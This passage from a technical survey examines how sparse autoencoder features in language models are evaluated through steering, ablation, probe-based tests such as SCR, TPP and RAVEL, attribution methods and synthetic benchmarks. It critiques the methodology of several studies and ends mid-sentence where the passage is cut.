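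Danilov and colleagues label each feature by its steering effect rather than by what activates it, which avoids the gap between the two. For each feature, a language model reads 72 steered texts and 36 unsteered ones and describes the most consistent change. They keep the feature only if that change appears in at least two of the six groups of steered texts, in at least 10 of the 12 texts in each. This is a strict test of consistency, but the unsteered texts are a weaker control because they don't test whether another direction of the same length would have the same effect.

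### What a successful edit shows

If a model writes about baseball whenever researchers amplify a "baseball" feature, then the feature's direction can produce text about baseball. But the model may not use that direction when it writes about baseball without steering, as in the earlier French example of an edit to an idle coordinate.

High strengths make the problem worse. With α at 2, Danilov and colleagues add twice the highest activation the feature reached anywhere in their corpus, so later layers receive an input that ordinary text may never produce. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes by one of the people behind a prominent steering benchmark, discusses whether a pathway is real if no input could ever activate it. The notes tentatively conclude that it is, but that it might not be relevant to anything. That hardly matters for controlling the model, but it matters a great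 deal for explaining it, so evidence for an explanation has to come from tests of what the model does without steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen go further and hold that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label, which seems too strong. In their experiments, a label derived from activations correctly predicts an effect on the output, which would be surprising if the label were badly wrong. But this shows only that what the feature responds to agrees with what its direction can do.

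### AxBench

Early demonstrations of steering were striking but had few baselines. The best known is Golden Gate Claude, in which Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude mentioned the bridge whatever it was asked. *Methodological disaster zone* objects that this work never compared amplifying the features with asking the model to talk about the bridge.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison on a large scale, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B:

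1. They take 500 concepts from the existing labels of SAE features.
2. For the methods that need training data, a language model writes texts with and without each concept.
3. Each method steers the model while it answers ten ordinary instructions, at a range of strengths.
4. A language-model judge gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent.
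5. They combine the three ratings into one score per answer.
6. They choose the strength for each concept on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the concept rating C, the instruction rating I and the fluency rating F:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Two samples from Jørgensen and Hansen, who use the same method, show how the scoring works. Asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a "China" feature wrote a guide to Beijing. The response got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature answered correctly and added a warning about drinking. That response got ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for a score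 of 1.5.

The averages below cover two layers in each model. The maximum is 2.

| Method | How it works | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction tells the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights for each concept | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained on labelled texts for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Mean activation on texts with the concept, minus the mean on texts without it | 0.239 |
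| SAE feature | The decoder direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | The weights of a classifier for the concept | 0.098 |

Prompting outperformed the other methods by a wide margin. Among methods that add one direction, the difference in means beat the SAE and took almost no computation. But the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", needs some qualification, because the probe's direction did worse than the SAE's.

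The choice of concepts should favour SAEs, since some feature supposedly represents each one. But it also makes the SAE's score depend on the quality of the feature labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" really promotes words about stadiums, the judge gives it a low score even though the direction does steer the model. The low score is therefore good evidence that a user who picks a feature by its label won't get the effect they expect, but weaker evidence that the dictionary contains no useful directions.

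### What changes when people choose the features

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by finding better labels. In their May 2026 preprint, they used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". The procedure has four steps:

1. For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. They treat the feature as a detector for a tag, predicting the tag whenever that share exceeds a threshold, and score every pairing of feature and tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.
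3. They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features that score very low on a separate measure of influence on the model's output.
4. They keep the 50 best pairs.

They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the chosen features. On several forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA and far above any that Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the features nearly matched it on the concept rating alone. Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from lost fluency or ignored instructions, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage".

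Removing the filter in step 3 hurt performance only modestly, which reduces the concern that the result is circular because the filter uses information about the output. The selected features still steered better than randomly chosen ones after their original automatic labels were restored. So the selection finds features that are easier to steer with, as well as giving them better names.

The near-parity with LoRA is based on scores for different sets of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score on AxBench's 500 concepts and compared it with SAE scores on forum tags that they had selected because some feature matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, probably because the labels are simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that choosing a strength for each feature also gave them an advantage over AxBench, but Wu and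 colleagues had already chosen strengths separately for each concept.

The scores might also understate how well the features steer. The judge gave a concept rating of 0 for "ornithology" to an answer in which Walt Disney starts life as a small bird and grows up among finches, and another 0 for "Spain" to a code sample with a comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some aspects more generously than the judge did, though the trial found no clear bias between methods. However, the method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

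A more basic difficulty is that the labels weaken the argument that an SAE needs no concepts named in advance. The dictionary is still learned without them, but people now supply the concept and the labelled posts, and choose the feature. Anyone with those posts could get a steering direction without an SAE by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on two groups of posts. Jørgensen and Hansen compare their features with AxBench's published baselines, which don't include this difference in means for the same posts and tags. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the dictionary contributes beyond the labels.

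*Methodological disaster zone* argues that SAE research still involves supervision, because researchers adjust the setup until the features look right. It also estimates that reproducing the training compute for Gemma Scope would cost over $200,000, enough to train a very large number of small supervised models. The estimate is less relevant to someone who downloads the finished SAEs for free.

The rebuttal shows that some features with accurate labels have the effects those labels predict. This is compatible with the AxBench result. AxBench tested whether an arbitrary concept from the label list could be steered through its feature, and found that it usually could not.

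### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If inaccurate labels explain poor steering, SAEs whose labels score well should also steer well. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five architectures and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820. Each SAE had about 16,000 features. They computed an automated interpretability score for each SAE over 1,000 features and an AxBench-style steering score over 100 of those.

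Kendall's τ between the rankings of SAEs by interpretability score and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. τ is the share of all SAE pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

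The correlation varies a lot between subsets:

| Subset | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| L0 about 50 | 0.54 |
| L0 about 80 | 0.35 |
| L0 about 160 or 320 | 0.18 |
| L0 about 520 | −0.22 |
| L0 about 820 | −0.05 |
| JumpReLU only | 0.42 |
| Gated only | −0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B only | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B only | 0.22 |

Each row for a sparsity level includes only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's value is clearly distinguishable from zero. The pattern suggests that interpretability scores somewhat predict how well features steer in very sparse SAEs, but not in dense ones. Jørgensen and Hansen contrast this with their own finding that denser SAEs also steer well. The two findings are compatible, because a dense SAE can contain features that steer well even if its interpretability score doesn't reflect this.

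These correlations are between averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE are better for steering, which is what a user usually wants to know.

Wang and colleagues also propose choosing features without using their labels. They amplify one feature, measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes, and favour the features that change it most in either direction. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 without selection to 0.29–0.40. An earlier selection method, based on a feature's effect on the output, reached 0.23–0.29. The reported improvement over that method is 52.52%, but it is about 30% when calculated from the three models' average scores. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which favours their method somewhat.

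They report that the correlation with interpretability disappears after selection (τ = −0.07) and conclude that interpretability is irrelevant to the most effective steering features. The calculation doesn't support this, because it correlates interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the resulting steering score. If one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.30, they end up equally good, but their gains are 200% and 50%. An SAE that starts with a high score has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could disappear even if more interpretable SAEs still steered better after selection.

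### When do two interventions have the same strength?

A comparison of directions is only fair at equal strength, and there are several ways to define that. One can give both edits the same length. One can also scale them until they change the model's output by the same amount overall, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before the edit (p) and after it (q):

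$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example, where the effect is how much each direction raises the score of the intended word.

| Matched by | Direction A | Direction B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 10 | Effect 2.0, KL 0.8 | Effect 1.2, KL 0.2 | A |
| KL of 0.2 | Effect 1.0, length 5 | Effect 1.2, length 10 | B |

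Direction A has more effect on the word per unit of length, but direction B has more effect for the same disturbance to the output. Reporting only one row could make either direction look more effective, depending on the row. Danilov and colleagues and Wang and colleagues scale each feature by its own peak activation, which equalizes neither length nor disturbance across features.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied this with real models in an October 2026 preprint, *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They took pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and computed how the activations of a fixed group of SAE features differ between the two. They decoded this difference into a vector and added it to the model's activations on one sentence to see whether the model switched from "is" to "are" or the reverse.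 They built the vector twice, once with feature activations from the SAE's own encoder and once with activations refitted by least squares, and rescaled the second vector to match the first.

On 304 new test cases for Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of the two versions differed by an average of 0.181 logits (the model's raw scores for tokens) when matched by total length, and by 0.021 when matched by KL. The encoder's version switched the answer in 175 cases. With length matching, the refitted version did not switch the answer in 11 of those cases and switched it in one other. With KL matching, the two versions made the same decision in every case. The choice of scaling alone could lead a researcher to conclude either that the two ways of computing activations disagree slightly or that they agree almost perfectly.

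Some of the agreement under KL matching is built in, because the method uses the model's output on the sentence under test, including the probabilities of "is" and "are". Leaving out those two words raised the average difference to 0.029 and lost two switches. On 24 cases of a different task, choosing between "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement (0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL and 0.085 for total length). Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat KL matching as a diagnostic. They test single next words in templated sentences, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to free text, but studies of free text still need to state what they matched.

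### Effect against strength

A dose–response plot tests a steering claim by showing the intended effect and the damage at each steering strength, for both the feature and control directions. The invented numbers below are for a "French text" feature and random directions of the same length.

| Strength | French output, feature | Fluent output, feature | French output, random | Fluent output, random |
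|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 25% | 95% | 1% | 97% |
| 2 | 70% | 88% | 1% | 93% |
| 4 | 80% | 35% | 2% | 60% |
| 8 | 15% | 4% | 2% | 5% |

The effect is largest at a strength of 4, but at most 35% of the texts there are both French and fluent. At a strength of 2, at least 58% are both. The evidence for the label comes from strengths between 1 and 2, where the share of French texts rises steeply, fluency barely drops, and the random directions have almost no effect. A paper that showed samples from only one strength could make the same feature look excellent, useless or destructive, depending on the strength it chose.

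Random directions are the minimum control. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that Activation Addition, an early steering method, already used random vectors matched in length at each token. A feature can easily outperform this control, though, because a random vector may lie mostly along directions that have little effect on later layers. Random vectors with the same covariance as the activations are stricter controls, as are the decoder directions of unrelated features. To test the label "French" specifically, the plot also needs a line for Spanish output, since a feature that promotes every Romance language would outperform all of these controls. Comparing the feature with a difference-in-means direction for French would show whether the SAE was needed.

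Averaging over features can hide the effect of steering. If one feature works best at a strength of 2 and another at 6, the average curve is low and broad and matches neither feature's curve, so the figure should also show each feature's curve behind the mean. If researchers pick the best strength for each feature, they should score it on prompts they didn't use to pick it.

Wu and colleagues plot the concept score against the instruction score as the strength varies, which gives one curve per method. This version of the plot doesn't need a common unit of strength, because readers can compare how much of the concept each method adds for the same loss of instruction-following.

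SAEBench applies a similar idea but suppresses features instead of amplifying them. In its unlearning test, Karvonen and colleagues suppress features that are active on text about dangerous biology and measure how far the model's accuracy on questions about it falls. They count only settings that leave accuracy on other subjects nearly intact, because otherwise the edit that damaged the model most would score best.

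## Does the model itself use the feature?

Steering can succeed even if the model doesn't use the feature when it processes ordinary text. Ablation is the usual test of whether it does, but a careless ablation partly measures the SAE's own errors. Even a careful one can miss a feature that the model uses or wrongly identify one that it doesn't.

### Ablation with and without the error term

An activation x is the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error term, e. Researchers can therefore ablate feature i in two ways, by subtracting its contribution from the original activation or from the reconstruction:

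$$x_{\text{kept}} = x - f_i\,w_i, \qquad x_{\text{dropped}} = \hat{x} - f_i\,w_i = x - f_i\,w_i - e$$

Let F(x) be an output of the model, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. Its gradient ∇F gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of x. For small edits, dropping the error term gives

$$F(x_{\text{dropped}}) - F(x) \approx -f_i\,(w_i\cdot\nabla F) \;-\; e\cdot\nabla F$$

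The first term is the effect of removing the feature. The second is the damage from the reconstruction, which is the same whichever feature the researchers ablate.

In the first worked example, the activation was (2.0, 3.5, 1.6) and the error term was (0.2, −0.1, 0). Suppose the later layers use only the first number. Feature B has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), so it contributes nothing to that number. If we ablate B and keep the error term, the first number stays at 2.0, which correctly shows no effect. If we ablate B and drop the error term, the number falls to 1.8. It would also fall to 1.8 if we dropped the error term and ablated any of the four features that are inactive on this token, so every feature in the dictionary would seem to matter.

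When the error term is dropped, a null edit, which changes no feature, measures only the damage from reconstruction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses the unedited reconstruction as its baseline and measures every ablation against it. This removes the shared damage from the comparison, but each ablation is still applied to a damaged activation, so its measured effect may differ from the feature's effect on the original activation.

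The replacement value matters too. Suppose a feature's activation is between 9 and 11 on every token. Setting it to zero changes it by about 10 units, which ordinary text never does. Setting it to its mean of 10 changes it by at most 1 unit, and tests whether the model uses the differences in activation between tokens.

### False negatives and false positives

In a hypothetical model, features A and B both signal French text. The later layers add their activations and cap the total at 1, so either feature is enough by itself. On a French sentence, both have an activation of 1.

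| Ablated | Total activation | French score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who ablates one feature at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. The gradient leads to the same wrong conclusion, because a small change to either activation leaves the total above the cap. Only ablating both features together shows that the model depends on them.

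Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 80 features active on one token make 3,160 pairs. A concept may also be spread over more than two features. Feature splitting makes this more likely, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that ablating one part of a split concept can understate the model's use of it. Ablating a "pig" feature that has absorbed "mammal" removes both concepts, so the effect may come mostly from removing "mammal".

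Ablation can also make a feature look important for the wrong reason. In the earlier counterexample, the French sentence has the activation (2, 0, 1), and the later layers add the second and third numbers to get the score. If we ablate a feature with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and an activation of √2, the activation becomes (1, −1, 1) and the score falls from 1 to 0. The score falls only because the ablation set the second number, which is normally inactive, to −1.

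Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing the parts of such a direction separately. Removing only the part along the first number, which the later layers ignore, leaves the score at 1. Replacement values from real text help rule out other artificial effects, though a mixture of values from two texts can still be unnatural.

### RAVEL: changing a city's country

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) uses replacement values from real text. It tests whether researchers can change one fact that a model has about an entity and leave the others alone. Karvonen and colleagues adapted it for SAEs:

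1. They prompt the model about cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender), and keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which it is most accurate.
2. To move Paris to Japan, they run one text about Paris and another about Tokyo, and encode the activation at the last token of each city's name.
3. They train a mask, which has an on-or-off switch for each SAE feature, to choose the features whose values they will copy from Tokyo to Paris. Half of the 7,000 training examples reward changing the chosen attribute, and half reward preserving the others.
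4. They copy those values, decode the result, put it in place of the Paris activation and let the model complete the prompt.
5. They score the edit on 3,000 other examples. The cause score is high if the model now places Paris in Japan. The isolation score is high if it still says that people in Paris speak French. The final score is the average of the two.

A mask that copies nothing would get a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1. A mask that copies everything would turn Paris into Tokyo and get roughly the reverse. Both average about 0.5, so an average of 0.6 is only slightly better than either. A supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained as an upper reference point averaged 0.87. Papers should report the cause and isolation scores separately, because an edit that fails to move Paris can have the same average as one that moves it but also changes its language.

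RAVEL scores the model's own completions, so a good score shows that later layers respond to the copied values. But the mask can combine many features, none of which has to mean "country" by itself, so the score supports a claim about a group of features chosen with labelled examples. The mask might also find a useful group among features with random directions, so the comparison needs a frozen baseline.

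Karvonen and colleagues leave out the error term in this test because keeping it often lowered the score by about 0.02. They don't explain why, but the error term from Paris may still carry some information about France. If so, the model uses country information that the SAE missed, and leaving out the error term hides this. The effect is small, but a paper that claims the features account for the model's knowledge should report the score with and without the error term.

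### Two tests that read out from probes

Copying a few influential features may be enough to change an answer even if many other features also represent the concept. Karvonen and colleagues therefore designed two further tests that ablate features. They reasoned that a concept disappears completely only if researchers have found all the features that represent it. These are the classifier tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did well.

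Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the probe learns gender along with profession. They find the features that contribute most to a separate gender probe, ablate them, and test the biased probe on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

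$$S_{\text{SCR}}=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where each A is an accuracy at identifying the profession, and the clean probe is one trained directly on profession. If the biased probe is right 65% of the time, ablation raises this to 80%, and the clean probe reaches 95%, the score is 15/30 = 0.5. The suite repeats this for other pairs of professions, and for product reviews in which sentiment is the unwanted signal.

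Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs no built-in bias. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. They ablate the features most relevant to class i and measure the new accuracy A_ij of the probe for class j, whose original accuracy was A_j:

$$S_{\text{TPP}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\big(A_j-A_{ij}\big)-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\big(A_j-A_{ij}\big)$$

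Suppose that ablating a class's own features typically lowers its probe's accuracy from 95% to 70%, while the other probes fall to 93%. The score is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. (The published formula subtracts the accuracies in the opposite order, which would make this clean result negative, but the description makes clear that higher should be better.)

SCR and TPP both keep the error term and usually ablate 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect. The edited activation then goes to a probe that the researchers trained, not to the language model's later layers, which is why the tests run quickly. A model may represent an author's gender in a form that a probe can read even if its later layers never use it to predict the next word. The tests are therefore evidence that a small group of features isolates a concept, but they can't show that the model uses those features.

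The sparsity level that gives the best scores also differs between tests. RAVEL and TPP scores were best at L0 values above 400, well outside the usual range, while SCR scores showed no such pattern. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in one feature, which makes each concept harder to change alone. This doesn't explain why the SCR results differ from those of TPP, a very similar test.

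### What a selection score can predict

Researchers usually look for candidate features whose activity correlates with a behaviour on ordinary text, then ablate them or steer with them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, preprint, October 2026) shows that the score used to select a feature generally can't determine what intervening on it will do.

Correlations and probes can't always show whether a model uses a feature. Suppose two prompts have the activations (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the model's outputs are 0 and 1. The later layers might return the first number, the first number plus five times the second, or the first number minus five times the second. All three possibilities fit both prompts, so any correlation or probe computed from the prompts is the same in each case. But adding 1 to the second number changes the output by 0, 5 or −5,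 respectively.

Guo and colleagues prove that if an edit moves the activation in a direction along which activations did not vary across the observed texts, no statistic computed from those texts and their outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect. Their test groups contained at most 11 prompts, whose activations can differ along at most ten independent directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A larger sample can reduce this particular problem by covering more directions.

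More text does not remove every problem, however. The usual way to turn a correlation into a prediction is to fit a line relating the model's output to the feature's strength and read off the slope, which is the probe coefficient. Guo and colleagues compare this with the first-order effect of the intervention,

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big]$$

where Δ(x) is the edit. They prove that the gap between the two predictions comes from exactly three sources:

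- The output may respond to the feature along a curve, so that a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's response near each activation.
- Other parts of the activation may change along with the feature. If two numbers are always equal and the model uses only the second, a probe on the first still predicts an effect of 1 per unit, while editing the first alone has no effect.
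- In an ablation, the edit is larger on some prompts than on others, and the model may be more sensitive on exactly those prompts.

Computing the first-order effect requires the gradient, which takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues computed the effect for SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming capitals, copying patterns and simple arithmetic.

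| Model | Steering: gradient effect as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Ablation: sign correct, gradient | Ablation: sign correct, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe therefore typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. For features chosen for their large coefficients, it overstated the measured effect of a small steering step by a factor of about 130 to 400. The gradient matched those measured effects almost exactly, as it should for small steps.

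The probe predicts the right sign only 17% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, but this doesn't necessarily mean it is systematically wrong. It reads only the last token, so it predicts zero for the many features that are active only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues count zero as the wrong sign. Probes that average over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects overall, so the gap in size is a more reliable result than the disagreement in sign.

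A feature that ranks high on a statistical importance test can affect the model's output less than a lower-ranked one. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as long. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

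The gradient also has limits. It predicted the right sign for nearly all features when the steering step matched the feature's highest recorded activation, but at five times that size, its predictions were off by more than half the predicted value for most features. At the smaller step, the gradient picked out the most effective candidate in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for the importance test and 1 for the probe coefficient.

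### When attribution methods agree

"Attribution" can also refer to methods that explain a probe trained on the features rather than the language model itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes on GPT-2's SAE features to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then used three standard methods, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input, to score each feature's contribution to the probe's answer. For comparison, they edited the features in the language model and measured how its score for "wonderful" changed relative to its score for "awful".

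When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods produced similar rankings, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But the methods' correlations with the size of the measured steering effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none reliably predicted the direction of those effects. Agreement among attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the features they pick.

This doesn't contradict the success of the gradient in Guo and colleagues' experiments, because their gradient passes through the language model's later layers, while these methods explain a probe that the language model doesn't use. However, the plain weights of a linear probe did predict the direction of steering effects, with a correlation of 0.41. That probe weighs all the features together, which may avoid some of the errors that come from fitting a line to one feature at a time. Also, errors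 in the overall size of the predictions don't lower a correlation.

Inactive features can make an attribution method look better than it is. Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so a method can match the ablation results better by giving inactive features low scores. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, SHAP scores computed for each sentence had an average correlation of 0.41 with the size of the ablation effects, compared with −0.27 for scores averaged over the whole dataset. When they kept only the features active on each sentence, the correlations were 0.20 for the per-sentence scores and 0.29 for the averaged scores. The study covers one small model and one simple task, but any comparison that includes inactive features has this problem.

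### Matched features that never activate

Researchers also argue that a feature matches a model variable by showing that the two have nearly the same direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests whether such matches also have the right effects. It uses a toy network that compresses 32 known properties into eight dimensions, representing 22 of them well and dropping the rest.

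Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features on this network, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately weak one with k = 13. For each of the 22 properties, he took the feature with the most similar decoder direction, showed the network inputs containing only that property, and ablated the feature. In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 ablations had no effect because the matched feature was not active on any of 500 inputs. Bal calls such features causally inert.

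The body of the paper doesn't support the abstract's claim that this failure affects up to 77% of features that pass a standard similarity test, a cosine of at least 0.90. It identifies only one of the 17 features as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92. Most of the others seem to have been poor matches from the start, so it is no surprise that they had no effect.

A second run of the experiment gives a fairer estimate. In the weak SAE, 18 of the 22 properties had a matching feature with a cosine above 0.90, and three of those features (17%) were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 properties had a match, and two of those features (9%) were inert, both with a cosine above 0.999. So a feature can match a property's direction almost perfectly and still be inert, though most matching features in this setting were not.

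All five failures have the same cause. The toy network stores some pairs of properties in opposite directions, v and −v, and the SAE learns one feature along v. Bal ignores the sign of the cosine, so the feature counts as a perfect match for both properties. But its activation can't be negative, so it responds only to the property along v. A comparison that kept the sign would have flagged these cases before any ablation. The failures resemble absorption but don't involve a hierarchy.

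These cases led Bal to distinguish two kinds of inertness. A feature is read-inert for a property if it doesn't activate when the property is present, so monitoring it reveals nothing and ablating it changes nothing. It is write-inert if adding or subtracting its direction doesn't change the property in the network's output. The five features were read-inert but not write-inert. In one case, ablating the feature had no effect, but subtracting its direction changed the output for the intended property 310 times as much as it changed the average of the others. Checking whether a feature activates therefore tests its use for monitoring, but steering with it has to be tested separately.

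The evidence for these rates is limited. The second run used one random seed for each SAE, and Bal tested each property alone, with no other active properties to compete with it. He also checked an SAE on GPT-2 against 83 concepts, each defined by a few handwritten prompts. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of the seven was inert. One in seven is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to above 50%.

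### Plotting predicted against measured effects

A scatter plot with one dot per feature suits a claim that the model uses the features. The horizontal axis shows the effect that the researchers predicted before ablating the feature, for example from the gradient. The vertical axis shows the effect they measured on new text, with the error term kept. If the predictions are right, the dots lie near the diagonal.

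The plot should also include control features drawn at random from the same dictionary. They should be active about as often as the claimed features, and ablating them should change the model's activation vector by a similar length, which is the feature's activation times the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, a feature might have a large effect only because its activation is large. In a related check, Guo and colleagues divided ablation effects by the length of the edit. The feature sets chosen by gradient still had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient.

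The invented numbers below show changes in the log-probability of a French next word when researchers ablate different features.

| Predicted effect | Measured effect | Range for matched controls | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.03 to 0.03 | The model's answer depends on this feature |
| −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.35 to 0.30 | The effect is no larger than that of an arbitrary feature |
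| −0.30 | −0.02 | −0.03 to 0.03 | The gradient fails for an edit this large, perhaps because another pathway compensates |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 | The feature is inactive, unused, or redundant |

Inactive features should have their own colour or be left out, since their dots sit at zero and make the predictions look more accurate than they are. The next step for the active features in the last row is to ablate each one together with others that respond to the same concept. A second panel could show these effects, and the dots for a redundant pair would then move away from zero.

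## Did the autoencoder find structure in the model or supply its own?

The control features in a plot of predicted against measured effects come from the same dictionary as the claimed features, so they can't show whether the dictionary as a whole reflects the model. SAE training always produces a dictionary, even from the activations of a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have tested whether a dictionary reflects the model by building activations from known directions, by replacing part of the SAE or the language model with random numbers, and by training a second SAE to see whether it learns the same features.

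### Activations with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so it could have learned the correct dictionary. All directions were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, closer to what researchers see in language models.

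| Architecture | Directions recovered, equal frequencies | Directions recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three failing architectures still had an explained variance of about 0.67. Only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a BatchTopK feature with cosine similarity above 0.8. With uneven frequencies, explained variance was about 0.71 for all four architectures. A sparsity–fidelity plot would therefore have shown no difference between an SAE that recovered 43% of the directions and one that recovered 8%.

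The 7–9% of directions that the SAEs recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. Given the range of frequencies, the most common 8% of directions supply about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% supply nearly 99%. An SAE that recovers 8% of the directions may therefore describe much of a typical activation correctly and still be nearly useless for finding rare concepts. The equal-frequency result is better evidence against reconstruction scores, because the failing SAEs could not raise their scores there by recovering only the most common directions.

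The setting is also unusually hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.1. With 20 directions active at a strength of 1, the readout along an inactive direction typically includes interference of 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions would then have readouts of at least 1, as high as a typical active direction's. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, with 100 random directions active, the interference would be only about 0.21, and fewer than one inactive direction in a million would have a readout of at least 1. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equal-frequency problem can be solved, but the other architectures might do better with less interference.

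TopK's success on simplified data may not carry over to language models either. TopK did not stand out when Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with random baselines on Gemma. They attribute its earlier success to the hard limit on active features, which leaves training less room for alternative solutions, but they suspect the advantage is an artefact of the simplified data.

### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlations

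Directions in the first experiment were active independently of one another, which is not true of concepts in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* adds correlations and a hierarchy. It generates each activation in five steps:

1. Draw a random number for each of the 16,384 directions, with some correlation between the numbers.
2. Make a direction active if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give the most common direction a frequency of 40% and the rarest a frequency of 1 in 2,000.
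3. Switch off every child direction whose parent is inactive, and leave at most one child active under each parent. There are 128 trees, which contain 10,880 of the directions.
4. Scale each child's strength by its parent's, so that a strong "dog" comes with a strong "golden retriever".
5. Add up the active directions, of which there are 34 on average.

The directions interfere less than in the 100-dimensional experiment. The average direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, compared with roughly 0.4 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

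Two scores use the known answer. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs SAE features with true directions one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the result:

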